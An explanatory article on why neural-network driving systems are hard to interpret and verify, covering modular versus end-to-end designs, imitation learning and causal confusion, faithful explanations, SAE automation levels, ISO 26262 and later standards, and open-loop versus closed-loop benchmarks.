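# Interpretable and black-box AI in self-driving cars, and why neural-network driving systems are hard to verify

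## How learned driving systems work and what makes one interpretable

A self-driving system combines sensors and software to steer a road vehicle and set its speed over long stretches of a journey, with or without a person supervising. Research on such systems began in Europe in the late 1980s and early 1990s with the Prometheus project. In 2005, a car named Stanley was the first autonomous vehicle to finish the Grand Challenge, a 142-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two years later, a car named Boss won DARPA's Urban Challenge, driving 97 kilometres in an urban area at up to 48 km/h. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) recount this history in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* and note that both cars ran on chains of separate programs, each with one narrow job.

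Since then researchers have turned more and more to neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network turns a camera image into a driving decision. Its developers can measure how often it drives well, but they have much more trouble explaining why it braked at a particular moment, or showing before the car goes on sale that it will brake whenever it should.

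A system is a black box when people cannot trace its decisions to understandable reasons, even with access to its code and all its learned values. It is interpretable when its designers built it so that people can read the quantities its decisions depend on. Most current designs fall between the two.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a car is travelling at 9 metres per second (about 32 km/h) past a row of parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 18 metres ahead. She is 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, so she will be in the way in one second. The car will reach her in two seconds if it does not slow down. The numbers are invented, but the situation is a common concern. In an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief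 executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, used an object appearing from behind a parked car as his example of a case where milliseconds matter.

A modular system divides the work into perception, prediction, planning and control, and passes readable data from each part to the next. Perception turns raw sensor measurements into a list of objects around the car. The list might contain a stationary van, then gain an entry for a pedestrian 18 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right, moving left at 1.5 metres per second. An engineer can check that entry against the camera image.

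Prediction estimates what a detected object will do next. For example, it might output a 0.8 probability that a pedestrian will enter the lane in one second. This is also a plain statement about the street that a person can disagree with.

The car then plans what to do. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) splits this work into mission planning (the route), behaviour planning (the manoeuvre) and motion planning (the trajectory, or the car's exact intended path and speed over the next few seconds). Here the route stays the same, but the manoeuvre changes from "keep lane" to "stop for pedestrian", and the motion planner works out a matching trajectory. Braking from 9 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 9² / (2 × 5) = 8.1 metres to stop. A delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes take effect adds 2.7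 metres, so the car stops about 7 metres short of the pedestrian. Anyone who opens the log can read all of these figures.

The control stage converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle and corrects for any deviation. A person can compare the planned speed with the speed the car reached.

A modular system's logs help engineers find which part failed. If the car hits the pedestrian and the log has no entry for her, perception failed. If she was logged but forecast to stand still by the van, prediction failed. If the forecast was correct but the planned trajectory went through her, that points to the planner. If the trajectory was good but the car did not follow it, that points to control. Kuznietsov and colleagues also find that errors are easier to trace in modular systems than in systems built as one network.

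Readable data between modules helps engineers narrow down where a failure happened, but it doesn't make the modules themselves readable. In a modern modular car, the perception module is usually a neural network. An engineer can see from the log that the network missed the pedestrian, but not whether the cause was her dark coat, the van's shadow or something no one would think of.

Dividing the system into modules can also make the driving worse. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the interfaces between modules as brittle, because engineers tune perception for detection scores that may have little to do with good planning, and the planner receives a simplified scene with information missing. For example, a pedestrian's feet might be visible under a van half a second before the rest of her. If the list of objects passed to the planner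 has no field for feet under a van, the planner loses that half second of warning. Zablocki and colleagues add that errors in one module propagate into the next.

On the same street, a pure end-to-end system uses a network to turn camera images directly into a steering angle and a target speed. A person can look at the input image and the output, such as "steering 0 degrees, target speed 0". She can also print all the intermediate numbers in the network's layers, but they have no labels, and the designers did not assign any of them to stand for a pedestrian, a van or the edge of a lane. She therefore has no list of objects or forecast to check.

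If the car stops in time, the network may have responded to the pedestrian or to the brake lights of a car further on. It may also have responded to the van, because the human drivers in its training data tended to slow down beside vans. All three responses produce the same braking command on this street. But a network that responds to vans rather than pedestrians will not brake on the next street, where the pedestrian steps out from behind a hedge.

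### What the weights are and how imitation sets them

A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes on the sum. In a common design, it passes on zero if the sum is negative. For example, a unit that receives 0.8 and 0.3, with weights 0.5 and −1.0 and a constant of 0.1, computes 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 and passes on 0.2. Most of the network's adjustable values are these weights. The first layer works on the brightness values of pixels, each later layer works on the outputs of the one before it, and after many layers the last unit outputs a steering angle or a speed. Such systems have millions of learned parameters, according to Kuznietsov and colleagues.

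Before training, the weights are more or less random and so is the driving. In imitation learning, which the literature also calls behaviour cloning, engineers record people driving and store each camera image xᵢ with the action aᵢ that the driver took. If f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for that image with weights w, training looks for weights that make the average error small:

L(w) = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − aᵢ)²

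Say one recording comes from a street like the one above, where the driver slowed to 4 metres per second, and the untrained network's output is 9. The squared error is 25. The training program calculates, for every weight, how steeply the error rises as that weight rises, and then moves the weight a small step the other way. A weight of 0.500 with a slope of 2.0 and a step size of 0.001 becomes 0.498. The program repeats this across the whole collection of recordings, many times over, and the finished weights are the sum of all those small corrections. (The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the network improves by trial and error, usually in simulation.)

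The recordings contain the driver's actions but not her reasons for them. The entry for that street records 4 metres per second without noting that she slowed for the pedestrian, so the model can reduce its error by using any feature of the image that regularly accompanies slowing down. Zablocki and colleagues write that such models are hard to understand partly because training may settle on spurious correlations instead of the actual causes.

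Imitation learning has two other problems. First, the same image of a crossroads may come with a left turn in one recording and a right turn in another. A network that minimises squared error over both will tend towards the average, which is to drive straight on. Conditional imitation learning addresses this by giving the network a command such as "turn left" along with the image. Second, human drivers rarely let the car drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from there. Once the network makes a small mistake, it enters situations it has hardly any data on, and, as Guan and colleagues describe, its errors compound until the car leaves its route or collides. To address this, ChauffeurNet, a learned driving model, adds artificially disturbed trajectories to its training data. Both remedies improve the driving, but neither provides a record of why the network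 chose a particular action.

Zablocki and colleagues draw on a distinction between an explanation's completeness, meaning how accurately it describes the system's inner workings, and its interpretability, meaning whether a person can understand it. A full listing of a network's weights is as complete as an explanation can get, but it is not interpretable. With enough patience, a person could follow every multiplication from the pixels to the brake command without error and still not know whether a pedestrian in the image had anything to do with the command.

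The same survey relays three questions, at least one of which an explanation should answer: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The weights help with the second question, because anyone who has them can run the network again on an altered image, for example with the pedestrian erased but the van left in, and see whether the car still slows. But a small change to the input can alter the output of these models dramatically, so a test on one image reveals little about how the car would respond to a child at dusk beside a different van. To explain the network's decisions from its weights, people need a way to summarise what it does across many situations, which the weights alone do not provide.

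Interpretability depends on a system's size as well as the type of mathematics it uses. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that even a system made entirely of understandable parts may have too many of them for an auditor to follow a decision through it. A list of braking rules in plain English is interpretable if it has ten rules, but probably not if it has ten million.

### From readable to opaque designs

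The two systems in the van example were chosen for contrast, and real designs fall between them. The term "end-to-end" does not separate these designs cleanly because, as Guan and colleagues point out, it has more than one meaning. In the narrow sense, it means direct regression from sensors to controls. In the wider sense, which is now more common, it covers any system trained as a whole for the final driving task, whatever its internal structure. Understanding AI reports that Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer that the term describes a way of training, not an architecture. Engineers can keep separate modules and still train them together.

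The most readable designs use separate modules, as Stanley and Boss did, with data formats that people chose by hand. A record for a vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether a turn signal is on.

The next kind of system is a jointly trained network with readable intermediate outputs. One example is UniAD, which Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point. It has parts for detecting and tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting motion and planning, and its designers organised them all around the planning goal. When the final plan is poor, training adjusts the earlier parts as well, so perception changes in whatever way helps the planner. In the van example, an engineer could still view a detected pedestrian and her predicted path.

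The engineer should be careful about what she concludes from the boxes on her screen, because they may show only part of what the planner received. In many such networks, the parts exchange learned vectors, which are long lists of numbers whose format is learned in training. Understanding AI describes a Waymo research system that represents each object this way, and suggests that a vector might encode the position of a pedestrian's head, arms and legs. The vectors keep information that a hand-made record leaves out. The planner could therefore brake because of something in the vector that the box does not display, or fail to brake even though the box is correct.

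Concept-based planners are meant to close that gap by first predicting quantities that people have named and then basing the decision on them. An early, related design is a network that predicts "affordances", facts about the scene that bear directly on driving. Sauer and colleagues, whose work Zablocki and colleagues review, trained one in a simulator to produce outputs such as "hazard stop" and "red light" instead of a steering command. If the car stops for the pedestrian, the "hazard stop" output should be on.

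The most opaque systems are networks that output only controls. ALVINN, from the late 1980s, mapped road images to steering commands. PilotNet, the modern reference point for this approach, did the same with a larger network trained on human demonstrations, and it controlled a vehicle on real roads. Guan and colleagues' survey is largely about how far the field has moved from that approach, so arguments about "end-to-end driving" that are really about PilotNet may not apply to newer systems.

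### Interpretable, post-hoc and faithful

Suppose the car stops at the van and its screen shows "Stopping for pedestrian". Whether we should believe that message depends on where it came from.

In the modular car, the explanation for braking could come straight from the planner's input. The planner braked because its list of detected objects contained a pedestrian on a collision course. If an engineer deletes that entry and runs the planner again, the car drives on. The planner is interpretable with respect to that decision because a person can read the entry the decision depends on.

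With the pure end-to-end network, the message has to come from another source. A separate program might examine the network afterward and highlight the image regions that most influenced its output, or a language model might write a sentence based on the scene and the braking. Both are post-hoc explanations: they come from a separate method or output that the driving decision does not depend on, so removing them would not change how the car drives.

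An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the decision. If a car displays "Stopping for pedestrian", the message is faithful if the network responded to the pedestrian. If it responded to a van instead, the message is false, even if there was a pedestrian and stopping was correct. A rough test is to erase the pedestrian from the image. If the car still brakes just as hard, the pedestrian was not needed for the decision, and the message is at best incomplete. Zablocki and colleagues observe that explanations from transparent systems are faithful by design, while post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful and may have been optimised to persuade users.

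Kuznietsov and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from justifiability, which is easy to confuse with it. A decision is justifiable if someone can explain why it was a good one, without describing how the system arrived at it. "There was a pedestrian, so stopping was right" justifies the braking even if the network reacted to the van. That may satisfy a passenger, but an engineer needs to know what caused the braking to predict what the car will do at the hedge.

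Researchers define "interpretable" differently. Zablocki and colleagues count post-hoc methods as one route to interpretability, whereas Kuznietsov and colleagues reserve the word for an inherent quality of the system and use "explainable" for a system that also outputs an explanation. The narrower definition is better for questions of safety because it distinguishes a system that people can understand directly from one that supplies explanations.

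### Automation levels and the operational design domain

The harm from a wrong decision depends partly on whether a person is there to correct it. The standard way to describe this is the scale of automation levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The table follows the short descriptions in the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026).

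| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Human, with support for steering or speed | Human | Human |
| 2 | Human, with support for steering and speed | Human | Human |
| 3 | System, under defined conditions | System | Human, after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
| 4 | System, under defined conditions | System | System |
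| 5 | System, under all conditions in which humans can drive | System | System |

Many articles still use the names from the previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which level 2 is "partial", level 3 "conditional", level 4 "high" and level 5 "full" driving automation. In both editions, the level applies to the feature in use, so one car may operate at level 2 on one road and level 3 on another. The levels also describe the role each party should play rather than what it does in practice, so a driver who ignores the road while level 1 cruise control is running is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards a level because it acts only for a moment, so a car that brakes by itself for the pedestrian at the van and otherwise leaves everything to the human is at level 0.

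The biggest change is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the human must watch for pedestrians. At level 3, according to Kuznietsov and colleagues, the human may do other things while the system drives, but must be ready to take control if it fails or reaches the edge of its permitted conditions. That readiness is of little use when a pedestrian is one second from the car's path. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's guide to the scale, *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, lists BMW, Ford and Tesla cars at level 2, Honda as the first company to sell a level 3 car, in 2021, and Waymo's driverless taxis at level 4. It lists no level 5 system as of early 2026.

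The "defined conditions" in the table are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a system is designed to drive. A level 4 taxi might have an ODD of mapped city streets, up to 40 km/h, without snow. According to Zablocki and colleagues, engineers need to know the situations in which the system fails and make sure that none of them lies inside the ODD. The operator can exclude snow by keeping the cars in the depot, but pedestrians can step out from behind vans on any city street, so a system that cannot cope with them should not drive there.

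### Verification and validation

Verification and validation both apply to a system within its ODD. Verification checks whether the system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks whether the system, and the requirements themselves, are adequate for safe driving in the real world.

A self-driving car might be required to stop at least 2 metres short of a pedestrian entering its lane if the car is travelling at up to 40 km/h and the pedestrian is visible from at least 25 metres away. To verify this, engineers could stage the situation on a test track with dummies, at different speeds and in different light, and measure how far from the dummy the car stops. Suppose the car passes every time.

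The pedestrian at the van became visible at 18 metres. The requirement does not cover her, so a car could meet it and still run her over. Validation is the process that finds this kind of gap, and further tests against the same requirement would not reveal it. Engineers might add a requirement that the car slow down beside parked vehicles that hide the pavement, and they would then have to verify that the car meets it.

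The design of a driving system affects how finely engineers can test it. If it has separate modules, they know what each one should produce and can test it alone. Using recordings in which they already know where every pedestrian was, they can count how many pedestrians appear in the perception output and check how early each one appears. A pure end-to-end network has no separate perception output, so testers can check whether the car slowed beside the van, but they have to infer why.

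## Why a trained network is hard to check against requirements

Before carmakers began using neural networks, they had an established way to check software against its requirements. They follow ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined which parts of the standard still work when engineers train software instead of writing it. The biggest problems they found concern the V-model, the order of work on which the standard is based.

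### The V-model, from hazard to code and back

In the V model, engineers work down one arm of the V from a hazard to code, adding detail at each step. They then work up the other arm through a series of tests, each of which checks the step opposite it.

Suppose a hand-written function brakes for obstacles. As in the earlier example, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the car at 5 metres per second squared. With a safety margin of 2 metres, a car travelling at v metres per second must start braking when the obstacle is closer than 0.3v + v²/10 + 2 metres. At 9 metres per second, that distance is 12.8 metres.

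| Step down | In the braking function | Matching test on the way up |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to brake and hits an obstacle | Engineers judge whether the complete car can still cause this harm in traffic |
| Safety goal | The car stops before any obstacle in its path | They drive the car at obstacles on a test track |
| Requirement | Brake when the distance falls below 0.3v + v²/10 + 2 | They run the complete software at many speeds and distances |
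| Design | One component supplies the distance, one supplies the speed and one decides | They connect the components and check that correct data arrives in time |
| Code | One line compares the distance with the formula | At 9 m/s, the function brakes at 12.7 metres and does not brake at 12.9 |

The hazard step also determines how strict the rest of the work must be. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) explains that engineers consider how likely the situation is, how well a driver could control it and how severe the injuries could be. They combine these into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous methods. Engineers assign this level to the safety goal, and the requirements derived from that goal inherit it.

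Engineers can follow each link in both directions. A reviewer can trace the comparison in the code back to the requirement it implements and the hazard behind that requirement. The tests can be precise because the requirement fixes the exact distance at which the output should change. If someone raises the margin from 2 metres to 3, the team can follow the links to find which tests to repeat.

### Where "detect pedestrians" breaks the chain

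The braking function needs the distance to the obstacle. If the obstacle is a pedestrian, a perception network usually has to detect her first. The early steps of the V model still work here. The hazard is that the car hits a pedestrian, the safety goal is that it stops short of her, and the requirement "detect pedestrians within 40 metres" follows from the goal. Salay and colleagues accept that engineers can state high-level requirements of this kind completely and trace them to hazards. The problem arises at the next step down, where a programmer would need to know exactly what counts as a pedestrian.

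A programmer defining a pedestrian might start with an upright shape between 0.5 and 2.2 metres tall that moves on two legs. This definition leaves out a man in a wheelchair, a child crouching over a ball and a woman carrying a mattress that hides most of her body. It may also include a shop mannequin or a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. The programmer can add a rule for each of these, but the new rules will have exceptions too.

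Salay and colleagues take up an argument by Spanfelner and colleagues that functions such as pedestrian detection may be impossible to specify, even in principle. Cars operate in a human world, so they have to recognise human categories, and there is evidence that rules capture these categories only partly and that examples are needed as well. Partial rules can still be useful. For example, a rule that pedestrians must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall lets the software discard false detections above that height, but it does not help find pedestrians the network has missed.

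Developers therefore train the network on labelled examples, which take the place of the missing specification. The V-model assumes that engineers have fully specified what a component should do and can verify each more detailed version against the one before. A training set is always incomplete, and it is not clear how anyone could show that a network trained on it will always prevent the hazard. Salay and colleagues point out that the training process does not verify the network either. Training adjusts the network to fit the examples, so a good fit is not independent evidence that the network is safe.

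The code does not help much either, because the same program could sort photographs of fruit with different weights. The weights determine how the network responds to pedestrians, and Borg and colleagues note that there may be hundreds of millions of them. A reviewer cannot identify one that implements the requirement.

This also undermines a common measure of test coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Processing a single photograph of an empty road runs almost all of a typical perception network's code, so the tests could score close to 100% before anyone has shown the network a pedestrian. Testers also can't write an equivalent of the precise tests at 12.7 and 12.9 metres for the network, because nobody knows where its boundary between "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" lies.

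Salay and colleagues suggest writing requirements for the data instead. For example, a team might require 2,000 images of people in wheelchairs, a quarter of them taken at dusk, and then check that the data set contains them. This verifies the data but not the network.

After training, the team can measure the network's error rate on images it has not seen. Suppose the network finds 9,990 out of 10,000 pedestrians, a miss rate of 0.1%. The ten people it missed might all have been in wheelchairs, and the average would not show this. Salay and colleagues add that an estimated error rate comes with only a statistical guarantee, and that dangerous situations may be under-represented in the data because they are rare.

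### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists 75 development techniques. Salay and colleagues checked whether each one could be used on a machine-learned component. They reported detailed results for the 34 techniques for individual software units, and found that about 40% of these did not apply at all. One of them forbids using the same variable name for different things, which has no meaning for a set of learned weights.

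Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, colleagues read the code together and follow what it does, which they cannot do directly with a neural network. Some techniques work unchanged, such as fault injection, where engineers might break connections in the network or change weights at random. But most of the highly recommended techniques that could be used unchanged were for the lower ASILs, so they help least with the highest-risk functions. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard should state the purpose of each technique, such as making the software easier to understand, and let developers achieve it in another way.

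They were more critical of end-to-end systems. ISO 26262 is written for systems with a stable hierarchy of components that people can understand and test one by one, and a single network from camera to steering has no such components. Even if researchers found parts of the network with distinct functions, retraining it on slightly different data could rearrange them. They therefore recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside components. Their example of an end-to-end system was the work behind PilotNet, so the objection applies less directly to designs such as UniAD. Retraining can still change the learned vectors that the parts of those designs exchange.

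A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through every requirement in Part 6, adapted them for components trained on labelled data, and proposed new requirements to fill gaps. Even so, it said the understanding of how to use machine learning safely was "still in its infancy".

Borg and colleagues found similar problems in a project that brought together Swedish research institutes and companies including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. They held six workshops on neural networks for perception, reviewed 64 papers and surveyed 49 practitioners. The workshop participants did not know whether ISO 26262 should treat a neural network as a single software unit or as a larger component, what "complete test coverage" would mean for a network, or which measure of accuracy a requirement should use.

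They also wondered whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure. Engineers could then compare a network's error rate with the numerical targets ISO 26262 already has for hardware failures. But the two kinds of failure behave differently. A worn component may fail at any moment, and a second copy will probably still be working. A network that misses a pedestrian in a certain coat and light will usually miss her again under the same conditions, and an identical second copy will miss her too.

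In the survey, 29 of the 49 respondents said their organisations had particular difficulty verifying and validating machine-learning features. Only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared for the change. The survey dates from 2017 and used a convenience sample recruited partly through LinkedIn. Only 20 respondents worked mainly in the automotive industry, and none considered themselves experts in machine learning. The survey is therefore better evidence of what worried safety engineers at the time than of how common the problem is now.

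Several papers in the literature review described the difficulty of specifying what a learning system should do, which the pedestrian example illustrates, but none of the reviewed papers proposed a solution. Borg and colleagues concluded that the industry probably needed new standards, because small updates to ISO 26262 would not be enough.

Both studies examined ISO 26262 before its current edition came out in 2018. According to ISO, its member bodies are reviewing a draft third edition of Part 6. UL's company blog post *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning and would not appear until 2027. In the meantime, developers can use three other documents.

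### Later standards and the developer's argument

A perception network can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk even when the camera is working, the program runs as written, and the weights are the ones that training produced. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the system deviate from it. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without such a fault, a subject it calls the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

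Under ISO 21448, harm can come from an insufficient specification or from insufficient performance. The earlier requirement to stop for pedestrians visible from 25 metres away was an insufficient specification, because it did not cover a woman who appeared at 18 metres. Failing to detect the pedestrian in the dark coat is insufficient performance. The dusk and the coat together form a triggering condition, the standard's term for a circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway.

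Developers using ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions and then improve the system or restrict where it may operate. They evaluate known dangerous scenarios and must also estimate the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk. Its examples include a criterion of one accident per X kilometres and a target of no hazardous behaviour during a test of Y hours, but developers must choose X and Y and defend the choice. The current edition, the first, dates from June 2022, and ISO's catalogue marks it for revision (ISO, 2022).

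ISO/PAS 8800 deals more directly with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of ISO document that is not yet a full international standard. In the introduction, ISO (2024) states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. The document instead offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It also gives guidance on the life cycle of data sets, deriving safety requirements for machine learning, and measures after the car goes on sale. One annex covers how to identify software units within a neural network, which was one of the questions participants in the Swedish workshops could not answer. The first edition came out in December 2024, and ISO (2024) has marked it for revision too.

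UL 4600, a standard from the US organisation UL Standards & Engagement, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its central requirement is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) covers the principles, tools and techniques for building and evaluating a safety case. The third edition of UL 4600, published in March 2023, added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

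These standards give developers a place to deal with the missing definition of a pedestrian, but they do not supply it. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) argue that the standards all rely on developers being able to list the ways a system can fail, but that the end-to-end networks that perform best are the ones whose failures are hardest to list.

Suppose a developer claims that her network detects pedestrians well enough for city streets at up to 40 km/h. She can show that the training data covers many kinds of people and weather, that the network missed very few pedestrians in tests, and that her company will monitor the cars in use. An assessor can check each piece of evidence and still doubt the conclusion, because it follows only if the network responded to the pedestrians themselves and not, as in the van example, to something that happened to appear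 with them.

### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to drive by imitating a person. Its camera images show both the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it.

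Training can favour this rule because it works well on recorded data. Suppose the driver brakes ten times in a recording of 2,000 frames. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each braking episode, before the light comes on, and in the first frame afterwards, when the image still shows the light on. That makes 20 mistakes in 2,000 frames, so the rule is 99% accurate. A network that looks for pedestrians has a much harder visual task and might well score lower.

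But the ten frames in which the rule fails to start braking matter most. When the network drives the car, nobody else presses the brake, so the light is off when a pedestrian appears. The network therefore does not brake, and the light stays off. This network, despite its 99% accuracy on the recording, would not brake for any of the ten pedestrians. Testing it on a second recording would not reveal the problem, because the light would accompany braking there too.

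De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification. It is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. As a result, a network can drive worse when it has more information. Covering the dashboard hides the light, so the network has to use the road.

The researchers tested the effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. Some networks received the expert's previous action as well as the normal input, and in the games the researchers drew it on the screen as a number. The previous action works like the brake light, because an expert who was moving left a moment ago is probably still moving left. These networks predicted the expert's actions well but tended to do worse when they acted on their own.

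The paper also cites results from another group in which two similar networks ranked in the opposite order on recorded data and in driving. The network that received a history of past observations predicted held-out human actions better than the one without it, but had nearly twice as many collisions on average when it drove. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratio does not mean much.

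Engineers can remove a misleading input only if they know which one it is, and the network may need that input for something else. For example, a network given only one frame cannot detect whether a pedestrian is walking towards the road or away from it. Codevilla and colleagues (2019) described a related problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In recordings, a car that is stationary at one moment is usually stationary at the next. A network that receives the car's speed as an input can therefore learn to keep a stopped car stopped, and may not move off when the light turns green.

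De Haan and colleagues tried to find the right inputs automatically. They first compressed each image into a small set of separate factors, x, and then trained one network to imitate the expert using any subset of them. A list of ones and zeros, g, states which factors the network may use, and the network computes

action = f(x ⊙ g, g)

where x ⊙ g means that each factor is multiplied by its one or zero. With 20 factors there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible subsets. Recorded data cannot show which subset contains the real causes, so the researchers used new experience. They either let the network act with different subsets and favoured the ones that earned more reward, or asked an expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions. In the games and control tasks, this recovered much of the lost performance after a small number of trials or questions.

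The method would be harder to use on a street. An image of a city does not separate neatly into a few factors, and a company cannot safely test a subset of factors that leaves out pedestrians by driving a car that uses it past real ones. Simulation avoids the danger, but the simulated street has to contain the same misleading clues as the real one.

Another remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learning network drive and adds an expert's corrections to the training data. Ghalan and colleagues used it in a simulator to train small steering networks. Each time the network left its lane, a program that followed the correct route supplied the steering the network should have used. In the brake-light example, the new data would include frames labelled "brake" in which a pedestrian is ahead but the light is off, so the shortcut would stop working. However, DAgger corrects mistakes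 only in situations that the network encounters during training.

### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

The same problem affected some of the tests researchers used to compare driving systems. In open-loop testing, they give a network recorded sensor data and compare its planned trajectory with what the human driver did next. A common score is displacement error, the distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions one, two and three seconds later. The network's plan doesn't affect the recording. In closed-loop testing, the system's actions move the car and change the sensor data it receives next.

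In open-loop testing, the car's own motion can reveal the answer. Suppose a human driver sees the pedestrian step out and starts to brake. By the time of the test frame, the car is travelling at 7 metres per second and slowing by 5 metres per second squared. From these two numbers, a simple program with no camera can calculate that the car will stop after 1.4 seconds and 4.9 metres. If the driver keeps braking at the same rate, the prediction is perfect, but only because the driver saw the pedestrian and the program was given the resulting speed and deceleration.

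Li and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* "Ego status" means the car's own state, such as its speed, acceleration and rate of turn. They found that the car was driving straight ahead in nearly three quarters of the data in nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. A small network that received the ego status and a route command, but no images, had displacement errors close to those of much larger networks that used cameras. Zhai and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2023 with a network that also received the car's past path.

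Two systems can get similar scores in different ways, so this does not prove that the larger networks ignored their cameras. Li and colleagues therefore also changed the inputs of existing camera-based planners. When a planner had access to the ego status, damaging the images affected its score much less than the researchers expected, while changing the reported speed had a large effect. They also proposed measuring how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road, because a plan with a displacement error of half a metre might still be in the lane or might be on the pavement.

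These results concern planners from 2023 and 2024 on one data set. They are part of why researchers now place less weight on such scores. Guan and colleagues write in their August 2026 survey that displacement error often fails to measure whether a car avoids collisions, follows traffic rules, makes progress along its route or recovers from its own mistakes. They describe several newer benchmarks that try to measure these things.

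Bench2Drive tests driving systems in the CARLA simulator, where other road users can react to them. A system that depends on a human driver's braking cannot rely on it there, because no human is driving and the car's speed results from the system's own earlier decisions. NAVSIM uses recordings of real driving. It moves the car along its planned path for a few seconds and checks for problems such as collisions and leaving the road, but the other road users follow the recording and do not react.

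NAVSIM also removed many scenes that were too easy and included a network without cameras as a baseline. In the 2024 results, this baseline scored about 66 out of 100, compared with 84 for TransFuser, which uses cameras and a laser scanner. The gap is clear, but 66 is still a high score for a network that cannot see its surroundings.

Researchers have since tried to make tests on recorded data more like closed-loop tests. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao et al., 2025) uses recorded scenes to generate images from places the car might have reached if it had driven differently. Researchers can then test whether a system recovers from a small mistake, without having to run a full simulation. Also in 2025, Waymo released WOD-E2E, a set of rare and difficult situations from real roads. It includes people's ratings of several possible trajectories, so a safe plan can score well even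 if it differs from what the original driver did. However, the test is still open-loop, because the plan doesn't affect what happens next.

Closed-loop testing does not rule out shortcuts either. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) examined leading CARLA systems, which received a series of target points along the route. They found that a car that had drifted out of its lane often recovered by steering towards the next point, not by using what it saw of the road. This helped its score when the points were close together and in the lane, but the car could cut the corner if the next point lay beyond a bend. Closed-loop tests reveal shortcuts that fail in the tested situations, but a shortcut that works there can still score well.

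### Retraining and earlier test evidence

When engineers find that the network has learned a shortcut or missed a pedestrian, they usually collect more examples and retrain it. With the hand-written braking function, they could use the links in the V-model to trace a changed line to the tests it affects. A network has no such links because many situations share the same weights.

In a simplified example, a car brakes when the score from its network's last unit is above 1. The score is 0.6a + 0.8b, where a measures how strongly the image shows a tall dark shape and b measures movement towards the lane. A pedestrian in a dark coat produces a = 1 and b = 0.4, so the score is 0.92 and the car doesn't brake.

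The engineers add her to the training data. Training raises each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights become 0.70 and 0.84. Her score is now 1.036, and the car brakes. But the score for a dark tree trunk at the roadside, with a = 1.5 and b = 0, also rises, from 0.9 to 1.05. The car now brakes for a tree it used to pass, and another driver might hit the car from behind. We can see the problem here because the inputs have names and there are only two weights. In a real network, engineers would probably find it only if they tested the tree again.

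The network may also change in ways unrelated to the new examples. Salay and colleagues explain that large networks can often fit the same data with many different sets of weights. Training twice on identical data can therefore give different results, and changing the data may produce yet another. Two networks can behave similarly overall but differ greatly inside, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment, especially those that depended on how the old network worked.

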